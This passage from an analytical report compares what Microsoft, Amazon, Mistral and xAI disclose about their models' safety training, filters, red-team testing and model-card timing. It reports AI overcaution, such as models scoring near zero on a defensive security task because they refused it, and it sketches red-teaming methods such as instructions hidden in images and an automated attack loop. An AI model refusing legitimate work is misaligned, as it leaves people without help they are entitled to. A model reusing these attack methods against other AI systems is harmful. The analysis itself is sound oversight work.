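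On the six-item checklist, the MAI report is stronger than the Phi-3 paper on method and known failures, and about as weak on quantities. Microsoft AI doesn't give the number of safety prompts, the weights in the reward or the effect of removing the safety training. It names its policy categories but doesn't give its rules for borderline requests. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation, announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), on a code of conduct for its models. A detailed code could include some of the missing rules.

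### Model cards and the models built on MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* includes almost none of this. Its section on safety techniques has a sentence about building AI to serve people and a reference to the technical report. Its entries for acceptable use policy and public data summary have a stock notice that the provider has not supplied the information. The company did publish a separate *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*, which adds that safety classifiers filter the training data and also run in products that use the model, as runtime filters.

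Microsoft AI has since built other models on this one. According to the *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), that cybersecurity model derives from the coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is based on MAI-Thinking-1. But the *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the coding model at 137 billion parameters, about a seventh of MAI-Thinking-1's size, so it can't be the same network with extra training. Microsoft may have trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs, or the two may share only data and methods.

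The safety results for MAI-Thinking-1 may not hold for models derived from it. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, as it had in the Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues used, and a cybersecurity model has to answer many questions that a general assistant might refuse. The *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* says that Microsoft AI's responsible AI principles informed the whole process of training, testing and deployment, a statement that would fit any of the company's models. The card is more specific about access, which the company restricts to a private preview inside one Microsoft security system because the model's abilities could also help attackers.

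In November 2026 Microsoft released seven more models, including MAI Code 2 and a second cybersecurity model. Its announcement, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), leads with cost. MAI Code 2, for instance, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

### Whose safety training is behind Copilot?

Copilot is Microsoft's name for a range of AI assistants, many of which have run on OpenAI's models. *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*, an article in The Stack, calls this a "fraught dependency" and raises the possibility of a similar one on Anthropic. When a Copilot product uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI has done most or all of the safety training, and any description of it would be in OpenAI's system card. Microsoft can add system prompts and filters, but the Phi papers don't describe those either. The Phi-3 paper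 is therefore probably not a description of the safety training behind a customer's Copilot product.

In some Microsoft products, the user chooses the model. GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, has a menu of models, and GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2 and a cheaper version to it in November. Two programmers using Copilot may therefore be relying on safety training by different companies.

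Microsoft's own documents are likely to become more relevant. The company wants to replace outside models, including OpenAI's, with cheaper ones of its own, as gen-ai.news (2026) reported in *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite*. Microsoft AI has already used conversation logs from the consumer version of Copilot, with personal information filtered out, to train MAI-Thinking-1 in honesty and style, though that doesn't mean MAI-Thinking-1 answers Copilot's users.

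### Does Microsoft disclose less as its models grow?

The Phi series offers some support for the expectation that a company will disclose less as its models become more capable and valuable. Phi-3 had a separate paper on safety training, while Phi-4 and the 2026 vision model had sections in their technical reports. The general wording of the MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card also fits this pattern, since that model has unusually sensitive abilities.

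MAI-Thinking-1 is strong evidence against the idea. It is far larger than any of the Phi-3 models and Microsoft sells access to it, yet the company described its safety training in more detail than Phi-4's and, in some respects, than Phi-3's. Microsoft AI says it hopes to encourage "a transparent and science-driven approach" to AI development. It may also have had a commercial reason. The report stresses that the company trained the model on "clean, enterprise-grade data" and did not copy other companies' models. Both are selling points for business customers, and a detailed report makes them more credible.

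A better explanation may be that Microsoft writes at length about a procedure when it is new. It did so for the break-fix cycle and the gated reward, and wrote less about models that reused or adapted an existing procedure. This pattern is tentative because there are only two long accounts, from different parts of the company. If it holds, the models most likely to lack a full account are the later ones in each family, including the coding models that Microsoft is now putting into Copilot.

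## What do Amazon's Nova reports say about safety training?

Amazon's descriptions of its safety training got shorter with each Nova report, much as Microsoft's did over the Phi series. But Amazon disclosed far less to begin with, and the fullest description in any Nova report is four sentences long.

Amazon sells access to the Nova models through Bedrock, its cloud service for running AI models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) covers the first generation, which Amazon announced in December 2024. It includes three models that write text (Micro, Lite and Pro) and two that generate images or video (Canvas and Reel). A larger model, Premier, followed in April 2025 with its own short report, *Amazon Nova Premier* (Amazon, 2025). *Amazon Nova 2* (Amazon, 2025) covers the second generation, four models that Amazon announced in December 2025.

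### The four sentences

According to the introduction to the first report, Amazon post-trained the three text models by running SFT, training a reward model on human preferences, and then using "methods like" DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). The goal was to match people's preferences in "both quality and responsibility". Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model cards also list PPO, which is a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

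The four sentences on safety come later, in a section on responsible AI (RAI). Amazon writes that it curated the pretraining data and then used both SFT and RLHF. For SFT, it created demonstrations of the behaviour it wanted in several languages, some with a single prompt and others with a longer conversation. It chose the data mix after running "helpfulness/harmfulness studies". For RLHF, it collected human preferences and added "an RAI-specific reward model". When it found a weakness in testing, it gathered similar examples for later training rounds.

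The procedure is sensible, and its last step resembles Microsoft's break-fix cycle. But Amazon leaves out the details needed to predict how the models behave. Its studies presumably measured the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, yet it published neither the results nor the mix it chose.

The separate reward model is the most informative detail. It could stop well-written harmful answers from earning high rewards, the problem Microsoft AI addressed with its gate, but only if Amazon combined the two scores in a suitable way. Amazon doesn't explain whether it used a gate or a simple average, or whether the second reward model fed into PPO, DPO or both. (A developer can use a reward model to choose the pairs for DPO.)

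Amazon also doesn't say which languages its safety demonstrations are in. The pretraining data covered more than 200 languages, with an emphasis on 15. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a service card from Amazon's cloud division, later listed the same 15 and warned that Nova's guardrails are "intended for use in optimized languages only". The warning is useful because Phi-3.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 both refused less reliably in some languages than in English. A company that offers a Nova chatbot in Swahili, which is not one of the 15, should not count on the guardrails.

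### Training, filters, policy and testing

Amazon organises its responsible AI work around eight "dimensions". It turned each one into detailed design objectives, but the first report gives only a one-line definition of each dimension.

| Dimension | Meaning, in brief | Main measures in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harmful output and misuse | SFT and RLHF |
| Fairness | Considering effects on different groups | SFT and RLHF |
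| Veracity and robustness | Correct output, even under attack | SFT and RLHF |
| Controllability | Being able to monitor and steer the system | SFT and RLHF; a partnership with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models |
| Privacy and security | Proper handling of data and models | SFT and RLHF; access controls; removal of some personal data |
| Explainability | Understanding and evaluating output | Research; tools for customers |
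| Governance | Good practice across the supply chain | Design reviews, staff training |
| Transparency | Helping people make informed choices | Watermarks in generated images and video |

Amazon says that only the first five of the eight govern model behaviour, and that it used SFT and RLHF for those. The last three mostly concern Amazon's procedures and products rather than how it trained the models. A watermark, for example, helps people recognise a generated image but doesn't make the model less likely to produce a harmful one.

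The paragraph after the four sentences describes two runtime filters. One checks prompts for malicious or illegal material and for attempts to get round the model's training, and the other checks the answers. Amazon calls them "a first and last line of defense" and writes that they let it respond faster to new threats or "gaps in model alignment". Amazon thereby admits that it expects its training to miss things. The filters also allow Amazon to change Nova's behaviour on Bedrock overnight without changing the model.

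Some sentences could refer to training, filters or both. For example, Amazon says it sorted attacks into categories, such as stealing sensitive data or triggering unauthorised actions, and used these categories "to build model resiliency". Amazon's post *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* is easier to follow because it treats alignment, guardrails and testing separately, but its passage on SFT and RLHF restates the one in the report.

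### Red teaming without results

Amazon wrote far more about testing than about training. Its internal red team developed more than 300 attack techniques and tried them individually and in combination. Some hid harmful content in an innocent-looking image to test whether the model would follow instructions in a picture that it would refuse in text. The team rated variations on each prompt by how well they worked and how new they were.

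Outside firms and researchers did further tests. ActiveFence, a content-moderation company, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. (For comparison, Microsoft's red team sent the Phi-3 models a little over a thousand.) Specialists tested what the models knew about weapons:

- Deloitte asked 30 questions about biology and judged whether the answers were accurate and would be useful to someone planning harm.
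- The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University used a set of 39 hazardous chemicals, including chemical warfare agents, and tried to get help with buying and remotely mixing chemicals.
- Nemesys Insights had eight experts in two teams spend six hours refining plans for a radiological or nuclear plot.

These specialist tests mostly measure how much help the model could give. That depends on its knowledge as well as how readily it refuses, so a model could pass because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

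Amazon also automated part of its red teaming with a method called FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming). It starts with prompts that human testers chose as likely to cause a violation. A language model reads some of these and writes similar ones, and Nova answers them. Prompts that produce a prohibited answer become examples for the next round, so the attacks can improve without further human effort. Amazon used the same system to look for needless refusals.

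The number of techniques, 300, shows how hard the testers tried, but Amazon doesn't report how often these attacks succeeded, so readers can't tell how well Nova resisted them. Amazon also doesn't report how often Nova refused harmless requests. The report names three public safety benchmarks but gives no scores for them, though it gives many of its reasoning and mathematics scores with margins of error.

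Amazon also used red-team findings in both its training data and its internal benchmarks. It writes that it kept updating the benchmarks to avoid overfitting, where a model does well on familiar test questions but not on new ones. The updates help only if the new test prompts differ enough from the new training examples, and Amazon doesn't explain how it kept them apart. A similar doubt applies to the 75% figure for Phi-3.

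### What changed in the later reports

The table compares the safety sections of the three reports.

| | First report | Nova Premier | Nova 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | April 2025 | December 2025 |
| Safety training | Four sentences on SFT and RLHF | One sentence that lists post-training among several stages | "Refinements" after red teaming, with no method |
| Filters | Separate input and output filters | "Runtime mitigations" | "Guardrails" carried over from the first generation |
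| New in red teaming | 300 techniques, FLIRT, four outside groups | Chemical synonyms; attacks on nuclear facilities | Automated tests of the models as agents; five more outside assessors |
| Refusal or attack success rates | None | None | None |

Amazon had some reason to write less in the two later reports. Both refer back to the first, the Premier report is an addendum to it, and repeating an unchanged method would have added little. But both also include the same sentence saying that Amazon continues to "edit and update the details" of how it implements its objectives, and neither describes any of the changes. Three of the four Nova 2 models can also reason at length before answering, which the first generation could not. Amazon tested Nova 2 with this reasoning on and off, but doesn't say whether it changed the safety training to account for it.

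In the Premier report, Amazon writes that its evaluations ensure consistent rejection of "unsafe or ambiguous prompts", but in the Nova 2 report it mentions only "unsafe prompts". Taken literally, the Premier wording would count over-refusal as a success, because a request for help with a locked filing cabinet is ambiguous until the user explains whose cabinet it is. Amazon may have changed its target or just corrected a careless phrase. It has not published a rule for borderline requests that would settle the question.

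Amazon also offers Premier as a "teacher" whose outputs customers can use to train smaller Nova models. Amazon does not discuss whether the smaller models learn Premier's refusal behavior.

The only table of results in Nova 2's responsible AI section shows how well the models classify harmful content written by others, a task Amazon describes as "not directly related to model safety". The scores below combine the share of harmful content a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct (higher is better).

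| | Aegis | WildGuard | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1 Pro | 84.4 | 75.3 | 45.8 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 85.8 | 84.7 | 56.5 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 81.4 | 84.9 | 54.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.2 | 83.5 | 58.9 |

Amazon reports "significant jumps" over the first generation. That is true of most of these scores, but Nova 2 Pro did worse than Nova 1 Pro on Aegis. Amazon also treats the results as a sign of "corresponding alignment", which goes too far because a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply with it.

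### The service card's percentages

The service card for Nova 2 Lite includes safety scores, which the technical reports lack. AWS tested the model on several private sets of prompts and gives scores for three of them.

| Prompts | Number | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to elicit harmful answers, for example about self-harm or animal abuse | 6,400 | Over 98% |
| Toxic, including violence, insults and hate symbols | 8,500 | Over 95% |
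| Designed to elicit biased answers | 1,400 | 95.8% |

The model therefore gave fewer than 128 unsafe responses on the first set. How good that is depends on how hard the prompts were, which nobody outside Amazon can check. Prompt difficulty made a large difference to MAI-Thinking-1's results. AWS also tested Nova 2 Lite on harmless prompts, but the card doesn't give the share the model refused.

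None of the three figures isolates the effect of safety training. AWS attributes the second to the product's "end-to-end guardrails", which suggests that the filters were on. It attributes the other two to "Amazon Nova 2 Lite", but the card uses that name loosely. According to the card, "the model filters the prompt", writes an answer and then filters the answer, so "the model" includes the filters.

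Two models with very different safety training can get the same score when they are tested with their filters on. Suppose one model answers 20% of harmful prompts and its filters block 90% of those answers. Another, with much weaker training, answers 80%, and its filters block 97.5% of those. Both products give a harmful answer to 2% of the prompts and score 98%. The difference would appear only if the filters failed or a customer ran the model without them. AWS warns that parts of the card don't apply to versions customised through SageMaker, another of its services.

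The card covers training in one clause, which states that AWS adjusts the model through SFT and RLHF to bring it closer to its design goals. The card also says that AWS uses a "robust adaptation method" to limit the damage to safety when customers fine-tune the model on their own data, but AWS doesn't identify the method or report how well it works. The issue may matter more for customers of Nova Forge, a service Amazon launched alongside Nova 2. It lets companies add their own data early in training, so they could alter the model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning would.

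Amazon described its training again for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire on AI risks. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out in November, a month before the Nova 2 Lite card, and its passage on SFT, RLHF and filters is almost identical to the card's. One answer includes the sentence "In this service card, we provide an overview of our methodology," so Amazon evidently copied parts of its answers from an earlier card.

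Amazon says it acquired some of its training data through synthetic generation, which means that AI models wrote it. This disclosure appears in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on openness, but not in the first Nova report. It is unclear whether the synthetic data includes safety demonstrations.

### How Amazon does on the checklist

The first Nova technical report still describes training in the most detail. The second column below combines the Nova 2 report with the Nova 2 Lite service card, both from December 2025.

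| Item | First Nova report | Nova 2 report and service card |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Eight dimensions in one line each | The same dimensions; types of harm; three examples of requests to refuse |
| Data | Demonstrations, human preferences and examples based on failures; no amounts | Nothing specific to safety |
| Method | SFT, and RLHF with a separate reward model; no settings | SFT and RLHF, by name only |
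| Measured effect | None | None for training; three scores for the finished product |
| Known failures | Types of attack, but not which ones worked | Guardrails limited to 15 languages; no success rates for attacks |
| Model covered, with its date | One account for five models | The card covers the release of Nova 2 Lite current on 2 December 2025 |

In its later documents, Amazon disclosed less about data and method and more about the product's performance. This may be acceptable for a business choosing a chatbot, because the business will use Nova with its filters on. But it leaves researchers less able to tell whether a published weakness in a training method affects Nova. The service card is clearer than Microsoft's Phi-3 paper about which release its results describe.

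Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published a further study of the same model in January, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The study tests whether the model is capable enough to pose severe risks and does not examine how Amazon trained it to refuse. LLM Reference's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) AI* lists a newer Nova model, the speech model Nova 2.5 Sonic, with a release date of October 2026, ten months after the Nova 2 report.

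### Why safety training matters more for Ergo

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office work. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* (2026). *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026), the company's announcement, opens with benchmark scores, speed and cost. On Amazon's own software tasks, for example, Ergo costs an average of $1.41 a task, about 10% less than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

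Amazon's approach to Nova relies heavily on filters, but a company that runs Ergo on its own servers can leave them out. Amazon also advertises that companies can customise Ergo with private data, though such training can weaken refusals. Any remaining protection has to come from Ergo's safety training, so a good account of it would be more useful for Ergo than for any Nova model.

The Nova reports don't cover Ergo, which a different group at Amazon, Frontier Model Research, introduced. Readers can check the model card that Amazon keeps with Ergo's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The most useful figures there would be refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, measured on the downloadable weights with no filter or system prompt.

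## What does Mistral publish about the safety training of its models?

Mistral publishes less about safety training than Microsoft or Amazon. As late as 2025, it described its open models in its documentation as "not tuned for safety" and left developers to add their own safeguards. The company now reports that its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, refuses nearly all malicious cybersecurity requests. Its announcements include very little about the training behind this result.

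### A safety prompt instead of safety training

The guardrails section of the company's first paper, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), describes a system prompt rather than safety training. The prompt instructs the model to help "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the chat version declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's own test. It still explained how to kill a Linux process, a harmless request that Meta's Llama 2 refused. The prompt slightly reduced general quality, from 6.84 to 6.58 out of 10 on a conversation test.

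The same prompt was less effective in the XSTest study, where the model did not fully refuse about one in eight unsafe requests. Mistral's perfect score may therefore be partly due to easier requests or more lenient grading.

A safety prompt works only while the deployer (the company or person running the model) keeps it switched on, whereas safety training changes the model itself. A school could switch the prompt on for a homework assistant, while a company that sorts reports of online abuse could leave it off so that the model doesn't refuse to read them. But the prompt doesn't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person has no reason to switch it on. Mistral later added the prompt to its paid service as an option that was off by default.

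*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the paper on Mistral's next major model, says in one sentence that the chat version was trained with SFT on instructions, then DPO on pairs of responses. That sentence doesn't mention harmful requests. The paper measures social bias, but in the base model, before post-training. When Mistral announced Mixtral in December 2023, it warned that without a safety prompt the model would follow whatever instructions it received. It added that preference training could serve the same purpose, but left that training to others.

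Mistral also offers runtime filters. In 2024 it launched a moderation service that classifies text into categories such as hate, self-harm and dangerous or criminal content. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a newer classifier with three billion parameters and open weights, which handles images as well as text. Developers can write their own moderation rules for it in ordinary language, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA*. Deployers decide whether to run these filters alongside Mistral's models and what to block.

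### What the model pages disclose

Mistral states its approach most plainly in its developer documentation. *Model weights*, a page that was current in 2025, lists the company's downloadable models, from Mistral 7B to the reasoning model Magistral Small. It describes them as "not tuned for safety" and directs readers who want safer models to a tutorial on guardrails. The list includes Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, so the policy extended beyond small experimental models.

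These models can still refuse requests despite being "not tuned for safety". Mistral 7B refused some unsafe requests even without the prompt. A model can learn to refuse from general conversation data or another model's outputs. A deployer can tell from Mistral's description not to rely on such refusals, but not where they come from.

The Magistral paper (2025) describes its training method in much more detail than the Mixtral paper does, but the method has little to do with safety. Mistral trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, with rewards for the right format, a correct answer, suitable length and keeping to the user's language, none of which would teach a model to refuse a harmful request.

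Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. In its model card, Mistral describes the chat version as "fine-tuned for instruction tasks" and doesn't mention safety training. The card lists three limitations, none of which concerns harmful requests. Dedicated reasoning models may reason better, models built mainly for vision may handle images better, and Large 3 is hard to run on limited hardware.

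In the card, Mistral does claim "strong adherence" to system prompts. Deployers who put safety rules in the system prompt depend on the model to follow them when a user argues. But a model that follows system prompts closely may also follow harmful ones.

Other organisations' pages about Mistral's models are no more informative. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page for customers who run Mistral Large 3 through NVIDIA, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as undisclosed. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* lists the amount of image training data for Mistral Medium 3.5, a 2026 model, as undisclosed. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, found no fine-tuning data, training code or paper for Large 3. It describes the model card as mostly information about running the model.

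These gaps are deliberate. In its help centre, Mistral says it keeps its datasets and "training logic" private to protect its intellectual property and maintain the quality of its models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes an earlier version of this policy. Protecting intellectual property is a normal commercial reason to withhold a valuable dataset or a new training method. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a list of what the model should refuse, or refusal rates before and after training, because these would give a competitor little help. Mistral doesn't explain how secrecy maintains quality.

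### What the governance pages add

Mistral also has a governance site with a page for each model family. For Large 3, Mistral lists a base version and an instruct (chat) version, both released on 2 December 2025, and offers a zip file of documentation. That file is the first place to look for details beyond those in the model card.

The site also carries public summaries of training content, which EU law requires. These are mainly for people, such as copyright holders, who want to know what material a model was trained on. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Ministral 3 8B, a small model released on the same day as Large 3, shows how little these summaries can reveal about safety training.

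According to the summary, Mistral trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources included public datasets, web pages, data from users of Mistral's other services, and material that people or AI models had produced for the purpose. Mistral generated some of the synthetic data with its Small 3.1 and Medium 3 models and with internal models, and bought more from other companies.

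The part of the form closest to safety covers the removal of illegal content. Mistral chose public datasets whose providers had already screened out such material, then applied its own filters and safety classifiers. Filtering may leave a model with less harmful knowledge, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse. The form has no question about refusals, and Mistral filled in one form for the base, instruct and reasoning versions together. If Mistral trained the instruct version on thousands of example refusals, they would fall under the general description of synthetic and human-written data, and readers couldn't tell that they were there.

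The summary lists Small 3.1 as a model on which Ministral 3 8B depends, and Mistral's paper on the Ministral 3 family describes making the small models by cutting down a larger one and training them to imitate a stronger model. Ministral could therefore have inherited some of its refusals from earlier models. *Model weights* covers Small 3.1, so at least one of the models involved was officially "not tuned for safety".

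AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gave the nearly identical summary for the smallest Ministral model a C for transparency and a C for usefulness. It found the descriptions less detailed than the official template requires. The summary for the 8B model gives its last update as 31 July 2025, four months before the release it describes. The lab dates the 3B summary to 31 July 2026, so the year 2025 is probably a mistake.

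### What open weights let outsiders find out

Mistral's open weights partly make up for this. Anyone with enough computing power can run a downloaded Mistral model without a filter or system prompt, whereas Amazon's customers can usually test Nova only with Amazon's filters on.

*Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the 8B Ministral 3 model on 30 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that a model should refuse, and scored the replies with an automatic grader. The model refused 77%, or about 23 of the 30, which the post calls "not great". With so few prompts, the rate on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The post also found that Mistral's recent models refused harmful requests more reliably than its earlier ones. If larger tests confirm this, Mistral changed something in its training that its model cards don't describe.

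Mistral released both the base and the instruct weights of Large 3, so outside researchers could also give both models the same harmful prompts and compare the responses. The difference would be a rough measure of what post-training did, the fourth item on the checklist. A base model often continues a prompt without answering it, which can look like a refusal. The comparison also couldn't separate the effect of safety training from that of other post-training, including the instruction training that made the model more capable of giving a harmful answer.

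A third option is to retrain the model. A researcher can fine-tune it on harmless data and measure how quickly its refusals disappear, or add safety examples and measure how much they improve it. A deployer can also add safety examples to make a product safer.

None of this reveals what Mistral intended. If a model answers a question about picking locks in tests, Mistral may have decided that such questions are legitimate, or its training may have failed to stop the answer. In the first case, the next version might behave differently only if Mistral changed its mind, but in the second, the behaviour might change by accident. Outsiders also can't tell from the weights how many safety examples Mistral used, which people or models wrote them, or in what order the training stages ran. And testing a trillion-parameter model thoroughly costs far more than sending 30 prompts to an 8B one.

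### Should deployers make the safety decisions?

Mistral argues that deployers should set their own moderation rules. In *Model weights*, it says it wants "to empower users to test and refine moderation based on their use cases". A hospital, a novelist and a bank need different rules, and the deployer usually knows more about its users than Mistral does. The argument has some force because a model that has learned to refuse anything resembling violence is a poor assistant for a crime writer.

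Mistral made the case more strongly in *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, its October 2026 announcement. It writes that in cybersecurity, "provider-level refusals can block legitimate vulnerability research and incident response". Defenders often have to reproduce a flaw to prove it is real, and an attacker would do the same. On a test of reproducing a flaw and then repairing it, Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral wants organisations to run the model under their own policies, because losing access to a model during an attack could itself be dangerous.

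There are two good objections to leaving safety to deployers. Some will handle it badly or not at all, especially small companies without anyone to write and test the rules. The deployer can also be someone who wants help with a crime. Safety training would hinder a person who can download a model but do little else, though it would not stop a determined expert, because fine-tuning can remove refusals.

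Mistral gives deployers tools to do safety work themselves. It supplies filters and a tutorial, and its Forge service offers customers the training environment it used for Large 4. This answers the complaint that deployers lack tools, but a company will use them only if it knows it needs them.

Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index on the day Large 3 came out, argued that it is "impossible" to properly evaluate a model's performance or test its compliance without documented data. He accused Mistral of "open-washing", or passing off open weights as open source, because it keeps its data secret. "Impossible" is too strong, since outsiders can measure refusals well enough without the data. But he is right that they can't check whether a test's questions were also in the training set, which would make its score misleading.

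Mistral's own argument is a reason for it to disclose more. Deployers who are responsible for safety need to know what the model already refuses, in which languages and how reliably, before they decide what safeguards to add. Without this information, each deployer has to repeat tests that Mistral has probably already done.

### Does Large 4 have safety training?

Mistral probably gave Large 4 safety training, although it has used other words for it. The company released a preview of the model on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral spent the three weeks in between on more reinforcement learning, guided by customer feedback. When it announced the weights, Mistral said the model's "built-in guardrails" distinguish defensive tasks from malicious ones. It reported an average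 refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest it had measured for an open model.

This is a clear change from "not tuned for safety". Guardrails built into the weights must come from training, but "built-in" could also describe a default system prompt. Mistral let selected security companies and government bodies test "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". If the model really was the same, at least some of the preview's moderation must have been in a filter or a prompt. The caption on Mistral's chart of refusal rates lists the benchmarks but not the filter or prompt settings.

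The table combines that chart with Mistral's chart of scores on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws. A dash means Mistral left the model out of that chart.

| | Refuses malicious cyber requests | Cyber Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 36% |
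| Gemma 4 31B | 84% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | – |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | – | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 57% |

Large 4 is ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on both measures, which supports Mistral's claim that a model can be useful to defenders and still refuse attackers. But the refusal chart doesn't include the two models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

The refusal rate is an average over the cybersecurity prompts in three public benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. There may be few such prompts, since only ten of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests are in its malware and hacking category. If Mistral used those ten once each and gave the benchmarks equal weight, one more refusal among them would raise the average by more than three points. The improvement over the preview was about two points, which is too small to show that the extra training made the model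 safer.

The benchmarks also contain many requests whose harmful purpose is obvious. Requests that an attacker and a defender would word identically, such as one to reproduce a known software flaw, are harder to judge. Large 4 has to help with many of these to score well on the Cyber Index, so an attacker could ask for the same help and claim to be a defender. A 96.6% refusal rate on openly malicious requests is little evidence of whether Large 4 would refuse that attacker.

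Mistral also writes that Large 4 handles defensive work "without unnecessary refusals". The Cyber Index score is indirect evidence for this, because a model that refused most of the tasks could not reach 51%. But the score doesn't measure over-refusal, since a model can fail a task by refusing it or by getting it wrong. It also isn't evidence about refusals on medicine, fiction or other sensitive subjects.

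### Large 4 on the checklist

| Item | What Mistral's announcements provide | What a full account would add |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Refuse malicious cyber requests and help with defensive ones | A rule for requests that could be either; other kinds of harm |
| Data | Text in more than 160 languages; customer feedback | The safety examples, their number and who wrote them |
| Method | Reinforcement learning; "built-in guardrails" | Whether the training rewarded refusals, and how |
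| Measured effect | Refusal rates for the preview and the final model | Rates before and after safety training, with no filter or prompt; needless refusals |
| Known failures | An average of 3.4% of malicious cyber requests not refused | Which requests these were, and which attacks work |
| Model covered, with its date | Separate figures for the preview and the release of 29 October 2026 | Whether the figures apply to the compressed version that Mistral also released |

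Mistral does best on the last item, where many developers are careless. It does worst on data and method, which it treats as trade secrets. Microsoft AI, by contrast, published a long account of its method for a commercial model of about the same size.

Mistral may fill some of these gaps. In the October preview, it promised further details of its "post-training methodology" as it worked towards releasing the weights. It also plans to build a new generation of specialised models on Large 4. Buyers of those models will need to know which requests Large 4 refuses and whether the specialised models still refuse them after the extra training.

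## When did xAI publish its Grok model cards, and what prompted them?

xAI's first model card to report safety tests is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the company released Grok 4, the model it describes. A short card for Grok-1, published in November 2023, had covered only technical details, intended uses and limitations. xAI has published at least six more cards since August 2025, some of them on the day of release. The Grok 4 card followed a public dispute over Grok's safety. But it came out on the same day as a safety framework that was already three months overdue, so the dispute may not have been the main cause.

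The company has since changed its name. Elon Musk founded it as xAI and merged it with X in 2025, and his company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and was using the name SpaceXSI by October. According to a footnote in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI is a trading name of XAI LLC. All these names refer to the same developer, but readers may need to search for its recent cards under the newer ones.

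### Release dates and card dates

The delays below run from the first known day customers could use the model, excluding private tests, to the date printed on the card.

| Model | Release | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None before August 2025 | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 (API and paid subscriptions) | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | Around the time of release | About a week at most |
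| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | In consumer apps by 7 April 2026; on Google Cloud from 14 April | 7 April 2026 | Unknown for app users; none on Google Cloud |
| Grok 4.3 | In the API by 15 May 2026; Google Cloud preview from 27 May | Not established | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 (API and coding tools) | 14 July 2026, revised 20 July | 6 days |
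| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 (API and coding tools) | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Not established | – |

xAI released Grok 4 to developers and paying subscribers without a model card, as Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4* the day after the launch. xAI published one six weeks later.

Programmers had Grok 4.5 for five or six days before its model card came out. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported Musk's announcement that the model would leave beta testing and reach the public on 9 July, but Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* reported that it was available a day earlier in xAI's developer console, its coding agent Grok Build and the coding tool Cursor. The card lists X and the consumer apps only as places where xAI planned to add the model later, so people who chat with Grok there could have read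 the card before they got the model.

By contrast, xAI already had Grok 4.20 in its web and mobile apps when it published the model's card, according to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which doesn't give a starting date. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* dates the model's release there to a week after the card, so Google's business customers could read about the model's safety tests before using it.

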